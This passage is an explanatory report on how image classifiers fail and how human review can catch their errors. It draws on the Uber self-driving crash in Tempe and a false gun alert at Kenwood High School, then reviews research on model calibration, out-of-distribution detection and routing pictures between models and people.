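The medical studies count errors but rarely trace one from beginning to end. Accident investigators do, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed account of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. It combined a camera with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so the case is not purely about image classification.

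The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. At 45 miles an hour, the car was more than 100 metres away and would have needed roughly 30 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road. But the system first labelled her a vehicle, then at other times an unknown object or a bicyclist, and never a pedestrian.

The repeated changes of label did more harm than any one wrong label. The system predicted an object's path from its past movement, but *Blind Spot* explains that it restarted its tracking each time the label changed, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving steadily towards the car's lane. With 1.5 seconds left she was already partly in that lane, and the system planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. The NTSB concluded that the repeated changes had left the system "unable to correctly predict the path of the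 detected object" (quoted in Streetsblog SF, 2019).

The design also made no allowance for people who cross a road away from a crosswalk. According to Smart Cities Dive, this was why the system did not classify her as a pedestrian or predict that she would cross. This is an extreme case of an expectation overriding the evidence. If a designer in effect sets the odds from the scene at zero in the formula from the previous section, no evidence from the sensors can raise them. Yet the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in the area during a one-day count in June 2018.

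The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then its normal braking could not prevent the crash. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, leaving that to the operator. Uber had also switched off the car manufacturer's built-in emergency braking.

The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact. A person would therefore probably have got this case right where the machine got it wrong. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it, so she missed almost the whole period in which the system was tracking the woman. The system warned her about a fifth of a second before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

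The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Investigators regarded her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked its recordings of them.

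Uber later changed the software and told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That may well be true, but Uber's engineers made the changes after they knew about this crash. Like a good score on a distortion that a network has trained on, the claim offers little assurance about how the software would handle the next unusual situation.

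### A false gun alert at Kenwood High School

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, people did look at the picture in time, and some of them saw that the machine was wrong. The school system uses software from a company called Omnilert, which searches the video from thousands of security cameras for objects that look like guns. On 20 October 2025 it issued an alert about a 16-year-old student who was sitting outside the school with friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the following timeline:

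| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first police officer arrives |

Police responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" drew their guns, then handcuffed and searched the student. The report did not indicate that the picture was doubtful or that the alert had been cancelled.

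Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner quotes the finding that the alert came from "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle" and that the software had not identified the crisp packet as a threat. The student was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at an angle, near his hip. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) adds that the investigators mentioned the object's reflective properties. An Omnilert spokesperson had earlier blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image.

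These explanations overlap, and separating them would take an experiment, such as running the software again with the packet edited out of the picture or the hand in a different position. Outsiders cannot do this, because the company declined to share the image, citing its privacy policy. Police showed the image to the student, who said it looked like a bag of crisps.

Other details come from a lawsuit that four students filed against Omnilert, the county and several officials on 17 November 2026. No court has ruled on these claims. The students' lawyers allege that the software put the probability of a gun at 90% (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026). They also allege that the company's reviewers missed the error and forwarded the alert to the school system (summary titled *Omnilert*). Omnilert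 has maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and passing it on for people to review.

If the allegation is right, one group of reviewers forwarded the image and a second group cancelled the alert within two minutes. This doesn't show that the first group couldn't recognise a crisp packet, because reviewers who can only forward or discard an image have good reason to forward anything doubtful. A missed gun is far worse than an unnecessary check by school staff. We also don't know whether the second group saw more in the image or relied on knowing what students usually carry after practice.

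The principal initially missed the correction. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, although most of them were supposed to use it only for information. The principal opened it on a phone, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that these steps could cause someone to overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that message only after police had cleared the school grounds.

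A simple calculation shows how sending an alert to many people can undo a correct decision. Suppose that twelve people besides the reviewers receive an alert, and that each has a 1% chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them calls is

1 − 0.99¹² = 11%

Sending the alert to fewer people, or withholding it until a reviewer has confirmed it, would change this figure, but a more accurate reviewer would not. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff use the company's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same form.

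No one stopped the response once it had begun, either. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the school system loses control of an alert when police become involved. The students' lawyers want dispatchers to check whether an alert is still active before sending officers, and to tell the officers when a call began with an AI system. An officer at Kenwood who knew the alert's status and that it came from an AI system would have had a reason to look at the image again before approaching the students.

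### What the incident record leaves out

Kenwood and Tempe are known because they ended badly. The OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that Kenwood was listed because the alert led to a student being handcuffed and searched. If the principal had noticed the cancellation at 7:17, the software would have made the same mistake, but it would probably not have been recorded. Incident collections therefore omit most of the errors that people catch, which makes human review look less effective than it is.

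People in Baltimore County, including the school system's own staff, caught a great many false alarms that never made the news. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts the service forwarded to the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures apply to the same period, the schools received 400 alerts for every 10,000 flagged objects, and fewer than four of those alerts required a call to the police.

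The students' lawyers argue that more than 99% of the alerts were false. This somewhat overstates the figures, because some alerts involved replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also don't show how many guns the software missed, and a miss may go unrecorded if the gun is never fired. Matthews describes a separate lawsuit over a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025. An injured student alleges that Omnilert's software was running and did not detect the gun, but no court has decided the case yet.

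Single incidents are also a weak basis for claims about bias. The inspector general found no evidence that race had affected the Kenwood alert, but the family of the student, who is Black, still believes that it did. Settling the question would require comparing false-alarm rates for students of different races holding similar objects.

Comparing the test cars with human drivers after the Tempe crash raises a similar problem. The NTSB found no record of a pedestrian injured or killed on that stretch of road in the previous ten years. About 16,800 vehicles a day travelled north along it, so if traffic was steady, human drivers had passed some 61 million times without hitting a pedestrian. A test car had caused one death there, but people looked at this stretch only because of that crash, which guarantees that the test cars look worse. A fair comparison would need every mile that both kinds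 of car had driven on similar roads.

Brant and colleagues could estimate how often their system missed serious disease because they sampled patients regardless of their screening results. A school system could do the same for false alarms by having people review a random sample of alerts. Missed guns are harder to count, because a random sample of ordinary video would almost certainly contain none. Someone would have to stage tests with replica guns, in the lighting and at the distances where the cameras operate.

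## Measurements of whether a model knows which images it will get wrong

A person can correct a classifier's mistake only if they see the image. Having them check every image would defeat the purpose of the classifier, so the usual rule is to send them the images on which the model's confidence is low. This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

### Calibration and ranking

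A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on about 80% of the pictures to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure of any mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the pictures into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of pictures in bin b and N is the total. A bin with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 75% has a mismatch of 15 points.

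A model can have an ECE of zero and still give no help in identifying which pictures it will get wrong. The background-only classifier in the cow and camel example was one such model, with 95% confidence and 95% accuracy on pictures like those in training. In use, its accuracy fell to 20%, so its calibration error would be 75 points if its confidence stayed at 95%.

To choose pictures, what matters is whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. The AUC, which Zech and colleagues used to score pneumonia detectors, can measure this too, as the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the highest softmax probability as a simple score for finding errors, and tested it on three classifiers:

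| Test pictures | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 86% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 5.0% | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |

The confidence scores were misleading as probabilities, but they ranked the pictures fairly well, with an AUC of 93%. That figure is less impressive when errors are rare. Averaged over the possible cut-offs, only about 43% of the CIFAR-10 pictures flagged for low confidence were errors. This is far better than the 5% expected from choosing at random, but more than half of the pictures a person checked would still be ones the model had right.

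### Calibration under shift

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that a simple correction worked well on most datasets. The correction, called temperature scaling, divides all of a picture's class scores z by one number T before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

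The developer picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on validation images. If there are two classes and one scores 4 higher than the other, its probability is 98.2% with T = 1 and 88.1% with T = 2. The model's answers stay the same, because the same class still has the largest score. With two classes, the order of the images by confidence stays the same too, so the correction brings the probabilities closer to the model's actual accuracy without making errors easier to pick out.

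In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested whether a correction fitted on familiar pictures still works on unfamiliar ones. They applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to ImageNet pictures and measured the calibration of a ResNet-50. They also tried dropout, which averages many runs of one network with random parts switched off, and ensembles, which average the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starts. The table shows calibration errors across the 80 distorted versions.

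| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 5.7 points | 10.2 points | 16.4 points |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1 points | 7.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Dropout | 1.7 points | 4.3 points | 10.9 points |
| Ensemble | 2.2 points | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |

Calibration worsened as the distortions grew stronger, with every method tested. Temperature scaling helped a lot with weak distortions but much less with strong ones. Ensembles were the most reliable overall. Their advantage does not seem to come from size alone, because on CIFAR-10 single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion. A more likely reason is that separately trained networks disagree more on unfamiliar pictures, as D'Amour and colleagues found on ObjectNet, and averaging their conflicting answers lowers the ensemble's confidence.

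An ensemble still does not reveal an error that all its members make confidently. It also takes several times the computation of a single network, although five networks gave most of the benefit.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such a network will make predictions with nearly 100% confidence on some inputs that are nothing like its training data.

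A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Take almost any input and multiply it by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on each score changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate pulls ahead without limit. If it leads a single rival by 0.5α, its probability is

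1 / (1 + e^(−0.5α))

which is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10. Temperature scaling only delays this, because the lead eventually outgrows any fixed T. The proof needs no two classes to have exactly the same rates within a region, which is almost certain in a normally trained network.

The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and a real picture cannot be scaled up indefinitely. But Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on inputs within the normal pixel range. A network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on its own test pictures, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on random noise. Confidence reached 100% when a search program adjusted the noise to raise it.

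The team then trained the network to be unsure about noise, including noise adjusted in this way. Average confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and to 26% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. But confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose ordinary photographs of other objects were the most like the training pictures. The method therefore worked best on inputs that a camera would rarely produce.

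### Newer classifiers

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models and found that two later designs without convolutions, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated. Their calibration also declined more slowly as distortions grew stronger. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar pictures but better calibrated on heavily distorted ones.

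*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) similarly found that current models had lower calibration errors on real-world shifted pictures than on familiar ones, while older models had higher errors. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because some newer models are underconfident, and an underconfident model's calibration error can shrink when its accuracy falls more than its confidence. For example, if a model's average confidence fell from 80% to 73% under shift and its accuracy fell from 88% to 72%, the gap between them would shrink from eight points to one.

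Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with realistic changes in the images, such as a different scanner or camera location. Models that started from a large pretrained network, such as CLIP, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of these pretrained models were the best calibrated. For a single model, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated pictures, here photographs of textures, to the set used to fit the calibration correction. Improving calibration on the changed images often worsened it on familiar ones.

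Small differences in calibration error deserve some caution because the measured error depends on the number of bins used to calculate it. Minderer and colleagues showed that, in one family of models, the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated than the others depending on the number of bins.

### Confidence stated in words

A vision-language chat model's confidence can be measured from the probabilities it gives to the words of its answer, or from the number it writes when asked how sure it is. The written number can be a weak guide. In *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), which tested models on degraded images, the written number separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.56, 0.61 and 0.69 for three model versions, where 0.5 is chance. One of the three gave a readable number only 64% of the time. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*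 (2026) reports that the internal probabilities were the better signal in two small models.

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. The method in *VL-Calibration* (2026) has the model describe the picture and rate that description, then reason towards an answer and rate the reasoning. It combines the two ratings with a harmonic mean:

confidence = 2 × c_vis × c_reas / (c_vis + c_reas)

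If the visual rating is 0.3 and the reasoning rating is 0.9, the combined rating is 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.6. A high reasoning rating therefore only partly makes up for a low visual rating.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether the confidence a model states depends on what it has just written, using a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and a version of it trained with this method. When they replaced the model's written description of the picture with a different one, confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases for the original model and in 82% to 90% for the trained one. Hiding more of the written answer lowered confidence modestly, but hiding all of it raised confidence again. When the original model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence moved by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases, and neither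 model became consistently less confident after such remarks.

The model's stated confidence can still be useful despite these results. The model still had the picture and the question when its written answer was hidden, so its confidence could reflect how hard the question looked. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a model could achieve a low calibration error just by learning how often it is right on questions of each difficulty. A system using that confidence could send a whole category of hard questions to a person, but could not identify which pictures within the category the model had got wrong. The tests used small models, mostly on mathematical problems with pictures, so the best chat models may behave differently.

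Internal probabilities don't reveal every error either. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) singles out wrong answers with above-median softmax confidence, because a system relying on softmax confidence alone would miss them.

### Unknown classes and misread ones

If a classifier's list of labels includes cows and camels but not zebras, any answer it gives for a zebra is wrong, and a person would have to supply a label from outside the list. For a cow on a beach, the right label is on the list, and the classifier's answer may be right or wrong. Research on "out-of-distribution detection" usually deals with images like the zebra, while someone trying to rescue a classifier's errors on its own classes is more concerned with images like the cow. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the two problems as separate tasks but used the highest softmax probability for both.

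A later score for finding unknown classes, called energy, uses the class scores z_k before the softmax:

energy = −ln Σ exp(z_k)

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between class scores. With three classes, an image with scores of 10, 5 and 5 gets the same confidence, 98.7%, as an image with scores of 5, 0 and 0. Their energies are −10.01 and −5.01, and the energy method rates the second image as more likely to be unknown because all its scores are lower.

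*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under the same rules. The table gives AUCs for telling pictures of known classes from pictures of unknown ones. "Near" pictures of unknown classes are hard to tell apart from the known classes, and "far" ones are easier. ASH, a newer method, alters the network's internal signals before computing a score.

| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
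|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 75.3% | 78.5% |

No method was best on every test. On ImageNet, ASH beat the 2016 baseline by a wide margin for far pictures but by only about two points for near ones, and on CIFAR-10 it was much worse than the baseline. Combining ASH with more varied training pictures raised the near score on ImageNet to 82.2%, the best of any combination. Among larger pretrained models, a classifier built on DINOv2 beat the standard network in every comparison, while CLIP was clearly better only on far pictures.

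Zhang and colleagues also added distorted pictures, drawings and ImageNetV2 photographs to the known classes. The near score on ImageNet then fell by more than 10 points for most methods, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for the baseline. The detectors were mistaking unusual pictures of known classes, such as dogs, for pictures of unknown classes.

Zhang and colleagues regard it as a failure when a detector flags a blurred dog as unknown, since a person would not call it unknown. For someone deciding which pictures to check, the flag is useful if the classifier misread the dog and a waste of time if it didn't. Flagging the dog lowers the detector's AUC in both cases, so a detector that is good at finding unknown classes may still be poor at finding the classifier's errors.

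### Setting aside the least confident pictures

In selective classification, a system keeps the model's most confident answers and sets the rest aside, for example for a person to judge. In the invented example in the table, the model gets 80 of 1,000 familiar pictures wrong and 300 of 1,000 shifted ones.

| Least confident pictures set aside | Accuracy on the rest, familiar | Accuracy on the rest, shifted | Errors set aside, familiar | Errors set aside, shifted |
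|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0% | 70.0% | 0 of 80 | 0 of 300 |
| 10% | 96.1% | 73.3% | 45 of 80 | 60 of 300 |
| 30% | 98.6% | 78.6% | 70 of 80 | 150 of 300 |

When people review the 30% of familiar pictures ranked most likely to be misclassified, the system is left almost free of errors. With the shifted pictures, reviewing the same share leaves more than one answer in five wrong. The ranking is still useful, since that 30% contains half of the errors, but people never see the other half.

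In practice, an operator is more likely to set a confidence cut-off, such as 90%, than to fix the share of pictures sent to a person. The number sent then depends on the model's calibration. If its confidence falls along with its accuracy, more pictures drop below the cut-off as they get harder, and the person reviews more of them. An overconfident model sends too few pictures for review. A figure such as the 90% alleged in the Kenwood lawsuit therefore means little unless someone has checked how often alerts with that figure are correct.

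Accuracy can matter more than calibration, however. Minderer and colleagues compared two versions of a network. The first had an error rate 8 points lower than the second, but a calibration error 0.9 points higher. They assigned a fixed penalty to each picture the system set aside and a larger one to each wrong answer it kept. The more accurate version had the lower total penalty whenever the system set aside up to 70% of the pictures. A rule for real use would also have to consider whether the person given a picture could identify it.

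### Estimating accuracy without labels

Confidence can also help estimate a model's accuracy in a new place before anyone has labelled pictures from it. One method, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled validation pictures. If the model is right on 92% of them, the developer finds the confidence level that 92% of them exceed. If 75% of the pictures from the new place exceed that level, the estimated accuracy there is 75%. Another method uses how often different models agree about the new pictures.

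Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods with 1,444 models on 29 datasets, all but two of them made up of images. They measured whether each method put the models in the right order of accuracy, with 1 for a perfect order, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed order. These are the results of the two methods on some of the datasets:

| Test set | What changes | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
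|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | new collection of pictures | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet-C | strong artificial distortion | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | period and region | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| iWildCam (wildlife) | camera location | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land only | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | ill women only | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on artificial distortions but generally fail on natural changes. The table suggests a narrower conclusion for these two methods, which also did well on ImageNetV2 and the satellite images. They did worst on groups for which a shortcut points to the wrong answer, probably because models are confidently wrong there. The methods worked well when Yu and colleagues instead split another dataset by class, which creates groups without a strong shortcut. Even a method that ranks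 every model correctly could overestimate all of them by 20 points.

A good accuracy estimate can still help an operator decide how to handle a whole site. If a model's estimated accuracy at a new camera is only 60%, the operator can have people check everything from that camera until someone has labelled a sample. But the estimate does not identify which pictures the model gets wrong. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 new pictures fall below the confidence threshold, and that the model is wrong on 100 of those and on 150 of the other 750. The estimated accuracy is the share of pictures above the threshold, 75%, which is correct because the 150 right answers below the threshold cancel out the 150 wrong ones above it. A person who checked the 250 pictures below the threshold would see only 100 of the 250 errors.

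## Calculating what a person and a model could achieve together

Sending a model's low-confidence pictures to a person helps only if the person is more likely than the model to classify them correctly. Researchers can study this by collecting a person's and a model's answers to the same pictures separately, then calculating how accurate different combinations of the two would have been.

### The ceiling and the router

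Suppose a person and a model each label the same 1,000 pictures, with these results:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 810 | 90 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 60 |

The model alone scores 90% and the person 85%. Perfect allocation, which uses a right answer whenever either has one, would score 94%. This is an upper limit, because reaching it would require knowing the right answers in advance.

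A router is a program that decides which pictures go to the person. Suppose it hands over 30 of the 40 pictures that only the person gets right, and 5 of the 90 that only the model gets right. Together, the person and the model then get 810 + 30 + 85 = 925 pictures right, or 92.5%. Handing over any of the other 870 pictures would take up the person's time without changing the score.

A less precise router can easily lower accuracy. If it handed over 30 of the 90 pictures as well as 30 of the 40, accuracy would not improve, and handing over a tenth of all the pictures at random would lower it to 89.5%.

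With the two accuracies fixed at 90% and 85%, the highest accuracy the person and model could reach together depends only on how many pictures both get wrong. The table also gives κ, the error consistency.

| Both wrong | Only the person right | κ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −0.14 | 100% |
| 15 | 85 | 0 | 98.5% |
| 60 | 40 | 0.41 | 94% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.77 | 90% |

If their errors were unrelated, the person and the model would both misclassify the same picture in about 15 cases. On LAION-C, κ between people and models was at most about 0.4, so the ceiling on combined accuracy for two observers this accurate would be about 94% or higher.

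Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, made the same calculation for 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. A standard network was right on 85.0% of them and a human annotator on 81.9%, but perfect allocation would have reached 95.8%. A simple router, which used the human answer whenever the network's confidence was below a cut-off, reached about 90%, achieving just under half of the possible gain over the network alone.

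The cut-off worked because people's accuracy was only weakly related to the network's confidence, so people did better than the network on pictures where its confidence was low. Pairing the network with a second network was less useful. Even if each picture had gone to whichever network classified it correctly, adding a network that was 90.0% accurate would have raised the score only to 92.3%, because the two networks made many of the same errors.

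These gains probably overstate what a person could add today. The team trained the networks on the annotators' error-prone labels, which lowered the networks' accuracy. They also chose the cut-off using the test pictures. The most accurate of the 13 networks gained only 2.7 points from the router, and networks trained on correct labels make very few errors on CIFAR-10.

### When to hand a picture over

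The best rule compares the two chances of being right:

hand over picture x if P(person right | x) > P(model right | x)

The operator can give an image to the person whenever the person is more likely than the model to classify it correctly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that no other rule using the same information makes fewer errors on average. If the person's time is expensive, the operator can require the person's chance of being right to exceed the model's by some margin.

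Giving each picture to whoever is more likely to be right is equivalent to using a confidence cut-off only if the person is equally likely to be right on every picture. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and the person 50%, the model should classify the picture despite its low confidence. If the chances are 90% and 97%, the person should classify it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer even though it is unsure.

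Even the best rule can fall well short of the ceiling. Suppose a router has no information to distinguish among 100 pictures, and that the person is right on 70 of them and the model on 60. The best rule gives all 100 to the person and gets 70 right. If the person's and the model's errors were unrelated, perfect allocation would get 88 right.

### Training a model to defer

Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, which trains a model to apply this comparison. For each training picture, the loss is the model's loss if it answers and the person's loss if it hands the picture over. Training therefore requires a record of the person's answers. They proved that if the person's loss is the same on every picture, the method reduces to an older one in which the model declines to answer when unsure. They tested learning to defer with simulated decision-makers because real records were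 hard to obtain.

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more class, so a network for ten classes has eleven outputs. Their loss for one picture is

loss = −ln p(correct label) − r × ln p(defer)

where r is 1 if the person got the picture right and 0 otherwise. When the person was wrong, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. When the person was right, the network also lowers its loss by giving some probability to "defer".

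Let m be the person's chance of being right on picture x. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training leads to these outputs:

p(label y) = P(y|x) / (1 + m)

p(defer) = m / (1 + m)

The denominators are the same, so "defer" has the highest output exactly when m is greater than the probability of the most likely label. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the picture shows a cow and a 0.4 probability that it shows a camel, and the person has a 0.8 chance of being right. The outputs are 0.33 for cow, 0.22 for camel and 0.44 for "defer", so the picture goes to the person.

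They tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures, each labelled by about fifty people, and drew one of those labels at random to represent an average person's answer. That person was right on 95.2% of the pictures, and the combined system on 96.3%. The network labelled 52% of the pictures itself and was right on 99.2% of those, which implies that the person was right on about 93% of the rest. A simpler method scored 95.1%. It trained one network to label the pictures and another to predict when the person would be right, then followed whichever was more confident.

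The system was only about one percentage point more accurate than the person alone, but it halved the person's work. This result does not show that the person was necessary, because, according to Mozannar and Sontag, a carefully tuned network of the same type can reach 96.2% accuracy by itself.

Training the classifier and router together also lets a network with limited capacity concentrate on the pictures that the person finds hard. In simulations with simple linear classifiers, joint training made the combined system 6.4 points more accurate than separate training did. Later researchers have extended the method to several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that Mozannar and Sontag's loss can still fail to find an error-free division of work even when the available classifiers and routers allow one.

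### When the pictures change

A good router still works after some changes in the pictures. In the first section's invented example, the model recognises 98% of cows on grass and 40% on sand, and the person recognises 90% on either. If the router has learned to hand the cows on sand to the person, the combined accuracy is 97.8% when those cows make up 2% of the pictures. If their share rises to 50%, the model's accuracy alone falls to 69%. The combined accuracy is still 94%, but the person's workload grows 25-fold.

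A new kind of picture is riskier because the router, like the model, has learned from past pictures. If the training set contained no cows on snow, the router has no evidence about how well either the model or the person recognises them. It may also rely on the same misleading background as the model. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about decisions such as setting prices, and proposes detecting unfamiliar cases separately and sending them to people.

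Sending unfamiliar images to people improves accuracy only if people classify them better than the model does, which is not always true. On three of LAION-C's distortions, for example, sending every image to people would have lowered accuracy.

Developers seldom check for this kind of failure. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of routers that choose between language models, found that few developers had explicitly tested their methods under distribution shift. One method has a guarantee that covers any mixture of the kinds of question it was trained on. A similar guarantee for images would cover a rise in the share of cows on sand, but not cows on snow if the training images included none.

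A router can also fail before the images change. When Mozannar and Sontag adapted the loss of Madras and colleagues to CIFAR-10, the network learned never to defer to the person. Its loss on the training images had dropped to zero while the person's had not, so deferring always looked like the worse choice.

### Combining both answers

A system can also use both the person's and the model's answers to every picture, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) did in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They took 1,200 ImageNet photographs from 16 classes and distorted each one with four levels of noise. A group of 145 people gave 28,997 answers and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. At least six people judged each picture. Five networks classified the same pictures. To vary the networks' accuracy, the team trained several versions of each on noisy pictures for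 different lengths of time.

A simple case shows why confidence matters. Suppose a network gives a picture a 60% probability of showing a dog and 40% of showing a cat, and a person answers "cat" with high confidence. If such answers are right 95% of the time and the two make errors independently, the odds of a dog are

60/40 × 5/95 = 0.08

so the combined answer is "cat", with a probability of 93%. If the person's confidence is low and such answers are right only 55% of the time, the odds are 60/40 × 45/55 = 1.23, and the combined answer is "dog".

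Their statistical model extends this calculation to 16 classes and allows for errors that tend to coincide. It can also correct for errors on particular classes, such as a tendency to mistake bears for dogs. The table shows the accuracy of one person combined with one network, averaged over the five networks.

| Information used | Least noise | Second level | Third level | Most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
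| Everything | 93.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 74.8% |
| No human confidence | 92.8% | 90.2% | 84.4% | 73.8% |
| No network confidence | 91.1% | 88.3% | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| Only the two chosen labels | 89.5% | 85.8% | 76.9% | 63.6% |

The network's confidence was more useful than the person's, partly because the network gave a probability for every class and the person gave only one rating. But asking people how sure they are takes little effort, and it improved accuracy at every noise level.

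### How unequal the two may be

Steyvers and colleagues also derived when a person and a network together do better than either two people or two networks. Let d be an observer's ability, measured as the number of standard deviations by which the score for the correct label typically exceeds the score for a wrong one. Let ρ be the correlation between two observers' scores. The abilities of the three pairs are then

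two people: d_P × √(2 / (1 + ρ_PP))

two networks: d_N × √(2 / (1 + ρ_NN))

one of each: √((d_P² + d_N² − 2ρ_PN d_P d_N) / (1 − ρ_PN²))

The team estimated the correlations at about 0.62 between two people, 0.71 between two networks and 0.33 between a person and a network. With these values, pairing a person with a network is best when the network's ability is between 0.79 and 1.39 times the person's. If the person is right on 80% of pictures with 16 classes, the network's accuracy must be between roughly 63% and 96%. This range widens to between about 36% and practically 100% if the person and network are uncorrelated, and narrows to between 79% and 85% if their correlation is 0.6.

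Outside these limits, a second observer of the better kind would help more than a mixed pair. It does not follow that the weaker observer is useless. According to the same formulas, adding a network raises the square of a person's ability by

(d_N − ρ_PN d_P)² / (1 − ρ_PN²)

which is never negative. An ideal combination is therefore never worse than the person alone, and by symmetry never worse than the network alone. In practice, someone has to estimate the correlations and abilities from limited data, and errors in those estimates can make a combination worse.

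The five networks date from 2017 or earlier, and stronger models now fall outside the limits on some kinds of picture. On LAION-C's luminance checkerboard, the best model scores 98.6% and an average person 53.1%. If the same correlations applied to LAION-C, that model would do better paired with a second model like it than with a person. On the glitched pictures, where the model scores 78.2% and the person 71.0%, a mixed pair would still be best.

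### Deferral in medical screening

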